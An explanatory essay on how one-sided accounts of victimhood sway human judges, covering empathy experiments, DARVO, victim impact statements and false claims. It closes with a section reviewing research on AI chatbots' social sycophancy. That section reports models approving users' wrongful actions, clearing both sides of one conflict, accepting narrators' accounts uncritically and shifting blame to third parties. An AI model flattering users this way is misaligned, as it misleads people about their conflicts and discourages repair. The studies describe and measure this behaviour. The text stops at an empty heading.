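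Hatred was uncommon across five studies with 1,121 people. 43% of the measurements came from people who were generous to their own group and treated both groups about equally. Another 43% came from people who showed some preference for their own group but no wish to see the other group lose. In the samples from Germany and the United States, people who were more generous to their own group were also fairer to the other, with correlations of about 0.5. These correlations should have been negative if loving one's own group made people hate others.

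Two of the studies also gave people the chance to do harm. In the first, 193 supporters of Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, rival German football clubs, could keep some money or put it into a pool that benefited fellow supporters and took money from the rivals. People who were generous to their own side contributed more, as did those who favoured it over the other. But generous fans couldn't help their own side without hurting the rivals, much as observers in many punishment games can't help the victim.

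The second study, of 425 supporters of the main American parties, added a pool that helped one's own side without hurting the other. Generous people mostly chose this peaceful pool over the harmful one. Generosity predicted contributions to the peaceful pool with a coefficient of 0.08, compared with 0.02 for the harmful pool. People who favoured their own side more strongly gave more to the harmful pool and less to the peaceful one.

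The coefficient of 0.02 was small but statistically significant, so some generosity still went into harming opponents. Together with age and gender, the two preferences explained only 4% of the differences in contributions to the harmful pool. These preferences are also measured by how people divide money, and a person can share equally out of fairness without feeling anything for the recipient.

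Böhm and colleagues also visited the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who often fight neighbouring groups across the borders with Kenya and South Sudan. They found that 54% of participants from the border area had taken part in violent conflict in the previous six months, compared with 16% of those who lived several days' walk away. The border participants were more generous to other Nyangatom, but no more biased against a hostile group. Most people in both areas already favoured their own group to a similar degree, which may have left little room for living near the enemy to increase the bias.

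Earlier experiments on parochial altruism have had mixed results. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) summarises ten of them. In one, participants helped their own group at the expense of a defenceless rival even though they could have achieved the same benefit without harming anyone. In another, people who were generally helpful and cooperative were no more likely than others to favour their own group. During an outbreak of violence in Northern Ireland, people gave less to charities on the other side, but also less to neutral charities and those on their own side. If conflict automatically increased love for the in-group, donations to its charities should have risen.

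### When general empathy softens prejudice

Some evidence suggests that being empathic makes people kinder to outsiders. In *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members*, Plieger, Marx and colleagues (2022) showed 621 Germans 11 photographs of suffering people. Half of the participants saw sufferers who looked white, and the other half saw sufferers who looked Middle Eastern or North African, in scenes the researchers matched as closely as possible.

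On average, participants were equally moved by both sets of pictures (4.59 and 4.56 on a seven-point scale) and equally keen to help. Xenophobic participants felt less for the sufferers who looked foreign, but this effect was weaker among those with high trait empathy. Participants with more trait concern were more moved by both sets, with correlations of 0.45 for the in-group and 0.53 for the out-group.

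These participants weren't typical of people in a country in conflict. About three-quarters were women, and on average they placed themselves left of centre. Each person saw only one set of pictures, so nobody had to choose whom to help. The study measured compassion and a wish to help, which don't show what a participant might do to someone who had hurt a fellow German.

Plieger and colleagues conclude that empathy training is important. That doesn't follow, because they compared people who were already more or less empathic. Their result can still be reconciled with the three-country study. A generally empathic person feels more for both groups, and if those feelings have opposite effects, they may largely cancel out. An appeal that makes people feel only for their own side's victims is much more likely to increase hostility. In the earlier example, raising both of Anna's scores by 10 leaves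 the gap between them unchanged, while raising only the score for her own party doubles it.

### Radicalisation

Some terrorists have also been devoted volunteers in their communities, which suggests that they don't lack empathy altogether. In their review *Sympathy-Empathy and the Radicalization of Young People*, Lavenne-Collot, Dissaux and colleagues (2022) suggest that some radicalised young people share their own group's suffering intensely but lose the ability or the will to imagine what the other group feels. Propaganda could encourage this by showing victims on only one side, whether or not the stories are true.

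This idea fits the notion of parochial empathy well, but Lavenne-Collot and colleagues present it as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also propose two other routes into radicalisation, one for people who lack empathy from the start and one for people whose empathy has become dulled. Together, the three routes allow for recruits with almost any level of empathy, so interviews with a few recruits could hardly disprove the account.

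In the most relevant experiment in the review, 238 adults watched ISIS propaganda videos. More empathic viewers became more absorbed in the stories, which supports the idea that empathy makes people receptive to propaganda. But they preferred videos promising personal glory over videos about sacrifice for the community. If pity for suffering Muslims had attracted them, one might have expected the opposite. Finding a video appealing in a laboratory also doesn't show that someone would join an armed group. Most empathic people never join one, so even if empathy influences some recruits, it would be useless for identifying them.

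### What narrows the gap

In the experiments with the Eagles and the Rattlers, a few sentences about each person reduced the gap by more than half. For example, some participants read that Bryan was expecting his first child and hoped to impress his new boss before taking leave, and then that his computer had crashed. Others read only about the crash. The average gap in the first experiment fell from 11.3 to 4.5 points with the added sentences. Nobody told participants to imagine Bryan's feelings or to stay objective, so the experiment avoids the problem with those instructions.

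The averages for each team show more than the size of the gap does. Each cell in the table gives the average without a description, then the average with one.

| Experiment | Empathy for own team | Empathy for other team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, minor events | 67.8 → 57.7 | 55.4 → 52.5 | 12.4 → 5.2 |
| First, serious events | 77.5 → 73.9 | 67.5 → 70.2 | 10.0 → 3.7 |
| Second, minor events | 65.8 → 59.7 | 54.0 → 55.2 | 11.8 → 4.5 |

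In every row, the gap narrowed mainly because participants felt less empathy for their own team. Their empathy for the other team rose slightly in two cases and fell in one. Bruneau and colleagues suggest that a mishap seems less important once you know about the rest of the person's life.

Whether this counts as success depends on what causes hostility. Reducing people's feeling for their own side may help if that feeling contributes to hostility, as the three-country study suggests. But if the main problem is indifference to the other side, the descriptions did very little about it. The experiments didn't measure hostility, so they don't show which explanation is right.

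The descriptions seem to have worked by making people forget who was on which team. In the second experiment, participants took a surprise memory test about 16 people. They assigned an average of 11.1 people to the correct team without descriptions and 9.7 with them. Guessing would give 8. But the descriptions improved their memory of what had happened to each person. Forgetting someone's group would be much harder in a real conflict, where a name or an accent can reveal it.

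A third experiment compared two kinds of description of the same length. Some participants read about a person's thoughts, hopes and personality, such as Melanie's wish to learn about philosophy, and others read about her hair and clothes. When the researchers matched the descriptions for how positive they were, the gap was 3.1 points for descriptions of the mind and 8.7 for descriptions of appearance. When they matched them for how engaging they were instead, the gaps were close to the earlier ones (3.4 and 8.8), but the difference between the two kinds of description narrowly missed statistical significance. This suggests that learning about a person's mind matters more than the amount of information learned.

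Another approach is to change what people believe about empathy. In *Using performance art to promote intergroup prosociality*, Hasson and colleagues told some of their 200 American participants that empathy is limited and the rest that it is unlimited. Everyone then read the stories of Syrian refugees who had survived torture. Those told that empathy is unlimited felt about 0.42 standard deviations more empathy for the refugees than the others did. This is a large effect for a few sentences, but the study had no neutral group, so the message about limits might have lowered empathy while the other message did nothing.

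*Brief empathy interventions online can decrease but not increase empathic tendencies* (Tagesson, Wallin and Pärnamets, 2025) tested this in five preregistered studies with 4,776 people. The studies added a neutral text about financial investments, along with messages that people can become more empathic or that society expects it. With the same refugee stories, the difference between the "unlimited" and "limited" messages was about half as large as before, and it appeared on only one of the two measures of empathy. The "unlimited" message didn't make people more empathic than the investment text.

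In that study participants averaged about 6 out of 7 for empathy, which left little room for it to rise. The researchers therefore made the stories less distressing in the next study, but the "unlimited" message still did not raise empathy. The "limited" message lowered one measure of it by 0.18 standard deviations. The estimate for the "unlimited" message was equally negative, although the researchers didn't count it as a real difference, so there is little evidence that one message lowers empathy more than the other.

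Tagesson and colleagues conclude that it may be easier to motivate people to withhold empathy than to feel more of it. Research on "imagine" and "objective" instructions supports this, since the "objective" instruction has the larger effect. It isn't clear that longer training overcomes this difficulty. In an earlier study they describe, first-year college students attended three sessions of about an hour each on the value of empathy and how to develop it. Eight weeks later, the students were better at recognising other people's positive emotions, but they felt no more empathy for members of other groups.

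## What one-sided accounts of victimhood do to human judges

In almost every experiment so far, the researchers guaranteed that the wrong had happened. Player A did keep the money, and the bank assistant did know that the fund was risky. You can't be sure that your friend's colleague wronged her, because you have only a *one-sided account*, a description of a conflict from only one party. Your sympathy for her and your anger at him both depend on that account.

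Knowing that an account is one-sided doesn't fully protect people from being swayed by it. In the 1990s the psychologists Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky gave people the facts of a legal dispute, along with one lawyer's arguments or both lawyers', and asked them to predict how jurors would vote. People who read only one lawyer's arguments leaned towards that side, even though they knew the other lawyer's arguments were missing. They were also more confident than people who had read both.

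### How victims and offenders describe a conflict

In *Victim and perpetrator accounts of interpersonal conflict*, Baumeister, Stillwell and Wotman (1990) had people write about a time when somebody made them angry and a time when they made somebody else angry. The same people wrote both stories, so the differences can't come from victims being nicer people than offenders.

| | Told by the victim | Told by the offender |
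|---|---|---|
| Reason for the act | Senseless or malicious | Understandable in the circumstances |
| Time span | Often the latest of several wrongs, with lasting harm | A single incident, now over |
| Apology | Seldom mentioned | Mentioned more often |
| Victim's reaction | Rarely excessive | Sometimes an overreaction |

Your friend might say that this was the fourth time her colleague had belittled her. The colleague might say that he read out two sentences because the figures in them were wrong, and that he apologised the same afternoon. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that some quarrels develop because a victim silently puts up with several provocations, then reacts to all of them. The offender notices only the last one and thinks the reaction is out of proportion.

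But the stories were about different incidents, and people may have picked a serious wrong to complain about and a trivial one to confess. Nobody knew what had really happened, either. Stillwell and Baumeister (1997), in *The Construction of Victim and Perpetrator Memories*, avoided both problems by giving everyone a story to read and retell while identifying with either the victim or the offender. Both groups distorted the story about equally, and more than a control group did, mostly by leaving out facts that didn't suit them. This happened in all three studies, including one in which they asked some participants to be as accurate as possible.

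These participants had suffered nothing and had no reputation to protect, so people in real quarrels may distort their accounts more. Your friend could be completely sincere and still have left out details that made her colleague's behaviour easier to understand. Her colleague's account would have gaps too, but he would probably mention some of what she left out.

### Victim impact statements

In American death penalty trials, the jury first decides whether the defendant is guilty and then hears further evidence before choosing a sentence. At that stage, the victim's relatives may describe the person they lost and how they have coped since, which lawyers call *victim impact evidence*. Because this evidence has no bearing on guilt, researchers can use it to study how feeling for a victim affects the sentence when the facts of the crime stay the same.

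Victim impact evidence can be very moving. Deise and Paternoster (2013), in *More Than a "Quick Glimpse of the Life"*, describe a California case in which prosecutors played a 20-minute video about Sarah Weir, a murdered 19-year-old. Her mother narrated it over soft music. The video showed Weir swimming, riding and spending time with her family, and it showed her grave near the end.

The US Supreme Court barred victim impact statements from death penalty hearings in 1987, partly because they could inflame jurors and partly because a sentence might depend on how eloquent the victim's relatives were. The court reversed that ruling in 1991, when a new majority thought jurors should learn how much harm the murder had done, since the defendant could present almost anything in his own favour. Neither side had much experimental evidence about how the statements affect jurors.

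In *Heavy Thumb on the Scale*, Paternoster and Deise (2011) recruited people from a large city's jury list who were eligible to serve in a death penalty case and showed them a videotape of a real sentencing hearing for the murder of a police officer. About half saw a version with testimony from the victim's relatives, and the others saw a version without it. Those who saw the testimony were more likely to choose death. They also felt more sympathy and empathy for the victim, felt more anger, hostility and vengefulness, and had a lower opinion of the murderer. Sympathy and empathy accounted for part of the increase in death sentences.

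Deise and Paternoster call the testimony in this case relatively mild, so a film like the one about Sarah Weir might have a larger effect.

The result gives some support to the view that concern is enough. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *STUDIES* (2025), which quotes from the study, participants who saw the testimony were also more likely to think that a death sentence would help the family recover. The sentence was their only means of helping the family. But anger and a low opinion of the murderer rose together with sympathy, so it is hard to know which led people to choose death. Someone who had already decided on death might also have taken comfort in thinking that the sentence would help the family.

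In *The Impact of Angry Versus Sad Victim Impact Statements*, mock jurors heard either angry or sad statements from victims' relatives. Only the angry statements led to more death sentences. Jurors were more likely to choose death if they became angry themselves, but not if they became sad. Those who heard the angry statements also said that evidence in the defendant's favour had mattered less to their decision.

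This fits the view that anger causes the harm. It doesn't contradict Paternoster and Deise, though, because sadness isn't the same as sympathy. A juror can be sad about a murder without thinking much about what would help the family. An angry relative may also give jurors the impression that the family wants an execution, and a sympathetic juror might then vote for one without being angry.

A harsher sentence may be justified. If the harm to a family should affect the punishment, jurors who have heard about it are better informed. But a system is much harder to defend when it gives two people different sentences for the same crime because one victim's mother spoke angrily and the other's wept.

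### When the accused claims to be the victim

An accused person can also claim to be the victim. The psychologist Jennifer Freyd coined the term *DARVO* for a common response to accusations, in which people deny the wrong, attack the accuser's credibility, and reverse the roles of victim and offender. In a survey of 138 students who had confronted somebody about a wrong, nearly 72% said the other person had done all three. That figure comes only from the people who did the confronting, and victims and offenders tend to remember such conversations very differently.

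Harsey and Freyd (2020), in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, had 316 students read two accounts of violence between a couple. An introduction made clear that the violence had happened and left bruises. In one version the offender admitted it and was sorry, and in the other the offender used DARVO. The students rated both people from 0 to 3.

| Average rating | Offender confessed | Offender used DARVO |
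|---|---|---|
| Victim's believability | 2.42 | 2.01 |
| Offender's believability | 2.15 | 1.40 |
| Victim's responsibility | 1.19 | 1.52 |
| Offender's responsibility | 2.34 | 2.13 |

DARVO made both people less believable, the offender more than the victim, but it also shifted some of the responsibility onto the victim. An offender could therefore gain from using it even if few people believed the details, because observers may conclude that both sides were partly to blame.

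The comparison may overstate DARVO's effect. When an offender confesses, the two accounts agree, so both seem believable. A plain denial might have done the victim as much damage as the full tactic. The order of the questions is also puzzling. Harsey and Freyd write that each account came directly before the questions about the person telling it, and that the victim's account always came first. Students who answered in that order would have rated the victim before reading the offender's account.

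In a second experiment, 360 students read statements from Sophia, who said that Jacob had forcibly kissed and grabbed her, and from Jacob, who said she had been drunk and had made it up to protect her reputation. Two-thirds of the students also read a short explanation of DARVO. Those students found Sophia more believable and Jacob less believable than the other students did. The explanation raised the share who wanted Jacob disciplined from 43.7% to 58% and lowered the share who wanted Sophia disciplined from 12.6% to 5.4%.

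The explanation made students more supportive of the accuser, but the experiment doesn't show that it made them better judges. A falsely accused man would also deny the accusation, question his accuser's honesty and regard himself as the victim. Harsey and Freyd acknowledge that nobody knows how often innocent people respond this way. To find out whether the explanation helps students tell true accusations from false ones, researchers would need to test them on both.

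Claiming to be the victim can help an accused person even without the denial and the attack. Harsey and Freyd cite experiments by Gray and Wegner in which offenders got less blame if they emphasised their own past suffering, but not if they emphasised their good deeds. The Jury Expert (2011), a journal for trial consultants, illustrates the contrast with two trials from that year. Lawyers for Casey Anthony presented her as a victim, and the jury acquitted her of murdering her daughter. Lawyers for New Orleans police officers who had shot unarmed people after Hurricane Katrina presented them as heroes, and the jury convicted them. The two cases differed in many other ways.

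*Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of the word "victim" itself. In the first experiment, 600 Americans read a news report in which a student named Emma accused another student, David, of sexual assault. Depending on the version, the report presented Emma as a victim of assault, presented David as a victim of false allegations, or used neither label. The researchers combined readers' ratings of empathy, believability, harm and responsibility into a score for each student, from 0 (least support) to 6 (most support).

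Support for David averaged 2.35 without a label and 2.77 when the report called him a victim. Whether David or a friend used the word made no clear difference, although one might expect readers to discount a self-serving claim. Support for Emma averaged 4.37 with or without the label. Readers always supported her more than David, even when he was called a victim.

In another experiment, the accuser was a man and the accused a woman. Calling the man a victim reduced support for the woman from 2.90 to 2.54, while calling the woman a victim made almost no difference. Perhaps the label matters most when readers wouldn't otherwise have thought of that person as a victim. The changes are small, and we can't tell from the combined score whether readers felt less sympathy for the accused woman or just believed her less.

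The label mainly affected readers who later quoted it when the researchers asked which part of the report had influenced them most. Flusberg and colleagues think these readers treated the label as information about who deserved support. That may be right, but readers who had changed their minds because of the label would be more likely to quote it.

### Sympathy for an offender in need

An accused person can gain sympathy without denying anything. Participants in *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* thought full punishment less appropriate when the person who had treated them unfairly was in need. The participants were 27 female students in China, and in each round another person had kept about 90 of 100 jointly earned tokens. Some of these people supposedly came from a poor rural school for children whose parents had left to find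 work elsewhere, and others from an ordinary school in a town. The women then saw whether a third party took away some of the unfair person's tokens.

The women's average concern for the unfair person was 4.68 out of 7 when that person came from the poor school and 1.58 otherwise. Their moral outrage was lower when the person came from the poor school (4.94, compared with 6.30), although the division was just as unequal. For someone from the poor school, they gave a partial penalty the highest average rating but still considered it inappropriate to let the person off entirely.

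These women felt empathy for someone who had just treated them unfairly, so an observer who has lost nothing might be even easier to win over. If you had eaten dinner with the colleague instead, and he had told you about caring for his dying father, you might have gone home feeling sorry for him.

However, the women may have been responding to a good reason as well as to a sad story. Many people think it is less unfair for a poor person to keep extra money than for a well-off one. Each woman also read about both schools, which made the contrast hard to miss. A better test would describe a misfortune unrelated to the offence, such as an illness, and tell each participant about only one offender.

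### False and exaggerated claims

People tend to think better of someone simply because another person has mistreated her. PsyPost's *Victims are perceived as more morally virtuous than non-victims, study finds* describes experiments in which Jordan and Kouchaki found this for many kinds of wrongdoing, whatever the victim's race or gender. They suggest that a high opinion of victims motivates people to help them and to punish whoever hurt them. When the facts are in dispute, an observer who sees a victim as a good person may be less likely to question her story, even though being hurt doesn't make someone honest.

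Some people take advantage of this. Flusberg and colleagues cite research by Ekin Ok, Karl Aquino and their co-workers, in which people who often presented themselves as victims scored higher on manipulativeness, callousness and narcissism, and were more willing to lie for a small bonus. But most people who describe themselves as victims may simply have had more to complain about, and a manipulative person can be a real victim, so a complaint of mistreatment doesn't mean that the person making it is probably manipulative.

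A false account can reach a large audience. In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a 15-year-old Kuwaiti girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, spoke to a group of US Congress members. In tears, she said she had volunteered at a hospital and seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of incubators and leave them on the cold floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story several times, and senators cited it when debating whether to go to war.

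The public did not know that Nayirah's father was Kuwait's ambassador to the United States, or that a public relations firm working for a group funded mainly by the Kuwaiti government had helped prepare her testimony. Amnesty International at first supported the incubator claim, but investigators it sent after the war found no reliable evidence that soldiers had killed babies this way.

The Senate voted for war by only 52 to 47, but nobody can show that the story decided the vote. Members of Congress had other reasons to support military action, since Iraq had invaded its neighbour and its soldiers really had killed and tortured civilians. Still, the story shows how little people may check an account of helpless victims and an enemy they already have good reason to hate.

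### What disbelief costs

Observers can also judge truthful victims unfairly. Niemi and Young (2016) mention long-running research on *victim derogation*, the tendency to think worse of people because they have suffered. This research began in the 1960s with experiments by Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons, in which women watched another student apparently receive painful electric shocks. Those who expected her suffering to continue rated her less favourably than those who could arrange for her to be rewarded instead. Lerner thought people want to believe the world is fair, so if they can't help a victim, they may decide she deserved to suffer.

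Lerner and Simmons's results seem to conflict with Jordan and Kouchaki's finding that people admire victims. Both could be true, since Jordan and Kouchaki's participants read about someone whom another person had wronged, while Lerner and Simmons's participants watched suffering that some of them could not stop. In either case, observers judge the victim's character by what happened to her, which is poor evidence of what she is like.

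People may also doubt a victim for reasons that have little to do with her honesty. Harsey and Freyd describe a study of sexual assaults reported to the Los Angeles police. The police were ten times as likely to declare a report unfounded if the person making it had a history of mental health problems, and three times as likely if somebody had questioned that person's moral character. We can't tell from these figures how many of the reports were true. But people with mental illness face a higher risk of sexual violence than others do, so routinely doubting them would leave some of the most likely victims unprotected.

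Disbelief can hurt victims even if they never go to the police. In the survey of students who had confronted an offender, the more the offender used DARVO, the more the students blamed themselves. Assault survivors who are blamed or disbelieved also tend to have worse post-traumatic stress symptoms, though this may be partly because people react badly to survivors who are already in a worse state.

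Proven lies about sexual assault seem uncommon. David Lisak and his colleagues examined 136 assaults reported to an American university over ten years and classified 8 as false. Nearly half of the cases never reached a conclusion, so the true number could be higher. We also can't infer much from this figure about arguments at work, where people are more likely to leave things out than to invent an attack.

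In August 2008 an 18-year-old in Lynnwood, Washington, reported that a stranger had broken into her flat and raped her at knifepoint. Two women who had fostered her thought she seemed strangely unemotional, and one of them told the police about her doubts. Detectives then questioned her about inconsistencies in her account until she said she had made it up. Prosecutors charged her with false reporting.

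More than two years later, police in Colorado arrested a man who had raped other women in the meantime. Among his belongings they found photographs he had taken of the attack in Lynnwood. The Lynnwood detectives couldn't have known in 2008 that she was telling the truth. But she hadn't named a suspect, so they could have kept looking for one without putting an innocent person at risk.

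## How AI models judge a conflict told by one side

Suppose your friend describes the meeting to a chatbot instead of to you. The chatbot is now the observer, and it has only her account. The explanations of why people side with a victim mostly depend on what the observer feels. But the language model that writes the chatbot's replies could side with her without feeling anything, because its training may have favoured replies that users like.

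*Sycophancy* usually means a model's excessive agreement with its user. Most research on it has dealt with factual claims, such as a user's belief that Nice is the capital of France. *Social sycophancy* is excessive affirmation of a user's actions, views or self-image. It is harder to detect because a quarrel at work, for example, has no reference answer to check the model's response against. A model can even take a user's side by disagreeing with her, as when she writes that she probably overreacted and it replies that she did what was right for her.

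### How training can favour the user

Developers often ask people which of two replies to the same message is better, then train the model to write more replies like the preferred ones. If people prefer replies that take their side, the model will learn to take the user's side. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for this preference in the data developers use, as part of *ELEPHANT*, a set of tests for social sycophancy. Among replies to 1,445 requests for advice, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings or views, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. In a second collection of 10,000 pairs, the figures were 5% and 4%. Preferred replies were also more likely to hedge instead of giving clear guidance. These differences are small, and the comparison can't show how much they change a model's behaviour.

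Developers may also want a chatbot to sound warm. In their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to give warmer replies can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Their instructions for rewriting replies, included in the preprint, were to keep every fact and about the same length, but also to express empathy, validate the user's feelings and sound like a message to a trusted friend.

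Validation was part of the instructions, so we would expect the trained models to validate people more. The loss of accuracy is more surprising, because the instructions ruled out changing any facts. It suggests that a model trained to sound like a friend may also become reluctant to correct people, as a friend might be. But accuracy can only be scored on questions with right answers, so we can't tell from this result how a warmer model would judge your friend's colleague.

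### How often models approve of what users did

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 models with human judges. They used 3,027 requests for advice and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict they were in and other users vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Voters had blamed the writer in all 2,000 posts.

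The researchers used another AI model to sort the replies, after checking its labels against human ones. Their measure, the *action endorsement rate*, is the share of approvals among replies containing explicit approval or disapproval of what the user did.

The main result is that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On requests for advice, humans affirmed the user's actions 39% of the time and the models averaged 48 points higher, or about 87%. Read literally, "49% more often" than 39% would be only about 58%. The models also approved in 51% of the Reddit conflicts and 47% of the harmful cases, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

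The measure counts only replies that take an explicit position, and most don't. A typical model took one on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The 47% for harmful statements is therefore about one in ten of all replies to them. Other replies may still approve implicitly. The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports that the findings held when the researchers counted implicit approval too.

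The Reddit comparison also makes people look stricter than they are. The human approval rate is 0% because the researchers chose posts whose writers had lost the vote, although some voters presumably took the writer's side. But Cheng and colleagues got similar results using judgments from paid online workers, and the models still approved of half the writers whom the crowd had condemned, which is a lot.

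These posts come from people others thought were in the wrong. The colleague in the dinner example would be like them if he asked a chatbot whether he went too far, and the result suggests there is a good chance it would tell him he didn't. The chatbot might also support your friend, and she might deserve that support.

### What approval does to the user

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how approval affects people. In the first two, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The voters had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had not. Participants then read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to approve or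 disapprove.

Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how many points higher or lower the ratings were after approval than after criticism.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| First (imagined conflict) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Second (imagined conflict) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
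| Third (real conflict) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

The experiments had no neutral group, so the results could mean that approval made people surer of themselves or that criticism made them doubt themselves. Experiments that compare "imagine" with "objective" instructions have the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues left out neutral replies because participants often took them as approval, which is a good reason but doesn't solve the problem. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, in which case the chatbot that criticised them was the one giving bad advice.

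A friendly tone made no clear difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. In the first experiment, half the replies sounded warm and human and half neutral and machine-like, and both kinds had about the same effect when they approved of the same behaviour. Making a chatbot sound colder would therefore probably not help unless it also agreed less readily. In the second experiment, telling participants that an AI system had written the reply made them trust it less but didn't weaken its effect.

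Participants rated approving replies as better and said they were more likely to use the same source again. Some described an approving model as "objective" or "fair". A company that judges its chatbot by user ratings therefore has little reason to make it more critical.

One possible reason why approval discouraged repair, according to the preprint, is that the approving chatbot was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. A user who hears little about the other side may be less likely to think of a reason to apologise. The analysis was exploratory, and the approving replies differed from the critical ones in other ways, so the omission may not have caused the effect.

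None of these outcomes is aggression. Someone who refuses to apologise may prolong a quarrel, but the experiments did not measure whether approval made anyone angrier with the other person or more eager to see them punished. The models Cheng and colleagues tested are also old. They included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which their developers have since replaced several times.

### The same conflict from both sides

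When a model approves of someone Redditors condemned, it may be flattering the user or applying different moral standards than Redditors do. Researchers can tell these apart by giving the model the same conflict in two separate conversations. In one, your friend describes the meeting and asks whether she was wrong to be furious. In the other, her colleague describes it and asks whether he was wrong to read out her sentences. A model that judges the conflict consistently should not tell both of them that they did nothing wrong.

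The table shows invented results for two models, each given 100 conflicts in which one person had wronged another. A model "clears" someone if it answers that the person was not at fault.

| Whom the model cleared | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wronged person | 50 | 50 |
| Only the wrongdoer | 5 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 5 |
| Neither | 5 | 5 |

Both models cleared the wrongdoer 45 times, so a test that used only the wrongdoers' accounts could not distinguish them. Model A mostly did so by clearing whoever gave the account, while Model B had odd moral views but usually kept to them. Model A scored 40% on the two-sided test and Model B scored 5%.

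In symbols, the score for *n* conflicts is

score = (1/*n*) × Σ *aᵢbᵢ*

where *aᵢ* is 1 if the model clears the first person in conflict *i* and 0 if it doesn't, and *bᵢ* is the same for the second person. The product is 1 only when the model clears both.

For ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 Reddit posts in which voters had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o rewrite each from the other person's side. They then measured how often a model told both sides they were not at fault. The average across 11 models was 48%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest rate, at 15%, and a small Llama model had the highest, at 68%. The rate was 40% for GPT-4o and 22% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had claimed to have made less sycophantic.

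The researchers got these scores by restricting the models to a one-word verdict. The models' ordinary, longer replies were less even-handed. GPT-5 accepted both people's descriptions of the situation without questioning either one in 81% of conflicts, and Claude did so in 59%. So a chatbot can avoid declaring your friend blameless and still treat everything she said about the person she accuses as true.

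A model can get a high score without flattering anyone. People in a quarrel leave out facts that don't suit them, and GPT-4o may have done the same when it rewrote the posts. Two people who each heard a different version might reasonably decide that the teller wasn't at fault. The best answer would often be that one account isn't enough to judge, but the one-word format didn't allow it. A model that blamed everybody would also get zero, the best possible score.

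In one attempt to reduce sycophancy, the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the model was judging someone other than the user. GPT-4o's score on the two-sided test fell only from 40% to 35%, and the largest Llama model's score hardly changed (67% to 68%). But the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o's longer replies validated both people's feelings or views fell from 69% to 29%, and for the Llama model it fell from 57% to 4%. These models seem to comfort the narrator largely because the narrator is the user. Their verdicts depend more on the account itself, so a model may be a poor judge of one-sided stories even when the person telling them isn't asking for support.

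Conversation with one side of a conflict may itself bias a model toward that side. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven openly available models the facts of 100 Reddit conflicts one piece at a time. The models either only read the facts or received them in conversation with a simulated user, played by another AI model. They gave a lower probability that the user was at fault when they were talking with that user.

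The difference was largest early in the conversation, when the user had mostly given background. The larger models corrected much of it as more facts emerged, and the final verdicts were not much less accurate on average. A user who asks for a verdict after two messages may therefore get a more favourable answer than one who tells the whole story. The models also played down the other person's reaction, and on 14 to 19% of turns they shifted responsibility from the user to third parties. The sample was small, and the largest model tested was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, so more capable models may behave differently.

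### Newer models, and the chatbots people use

Researchers usually test models through a programming interface for software developers. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add instructions about how the chatbot should behave. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used part of ELEPHANT to compare these two kinds of access for four newer models. The table combines four behaviours: validating the user, softening criticism, accepting the user's description of events, and clearing both sides of a conflict.

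| Model | Programming interface | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Three of the four models were more sycophantic on their websites than through their programming interfaces. On the two-sided test alone, ChatGPT's score was 24 points higher on the website, but DeepSeek's fell from 82.3% to 43.0%. Klem and Peters suggest that companies' instructions to be warm and supportive could explain why most models were more sycophantic on the websites, though they couldn't tell which feature of the websites was responsible. They cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on programming interfaces, so published scores may be too low for the chatbots that most people use.

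The 81.6% score counts replies that tell a distressed person her feelings make sense and replies that criticise her gently. Either may be the right thing to do, so the score doesn't measure the share of bad replies. Klem and Peters acknowledge this, and regard clearing both sides of blame as the clearest sign of excessive agreement.

The two-sided score is also the easiest to compare with earlier results, and it shows no sign of steady improvement. An older DeepSeek model scored 65% in ELEPHANT, while the newer one scored 82.3% through the same kind of interface. But these are different types of model, and companies can change a chatbot's behaviour at any time.

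Klem and Peters also kept *reasoning*, in which a model works through a problem before answering, off or low wherever they could control it, which may have raised the scores. In a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, Wang (2026) gave the two-sided test to DeepSeek R1, which reasons this way, and reported less siding with both narrators. That is only one model, so it is too early to say that reasoning solves the problem.

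### Who gets believed

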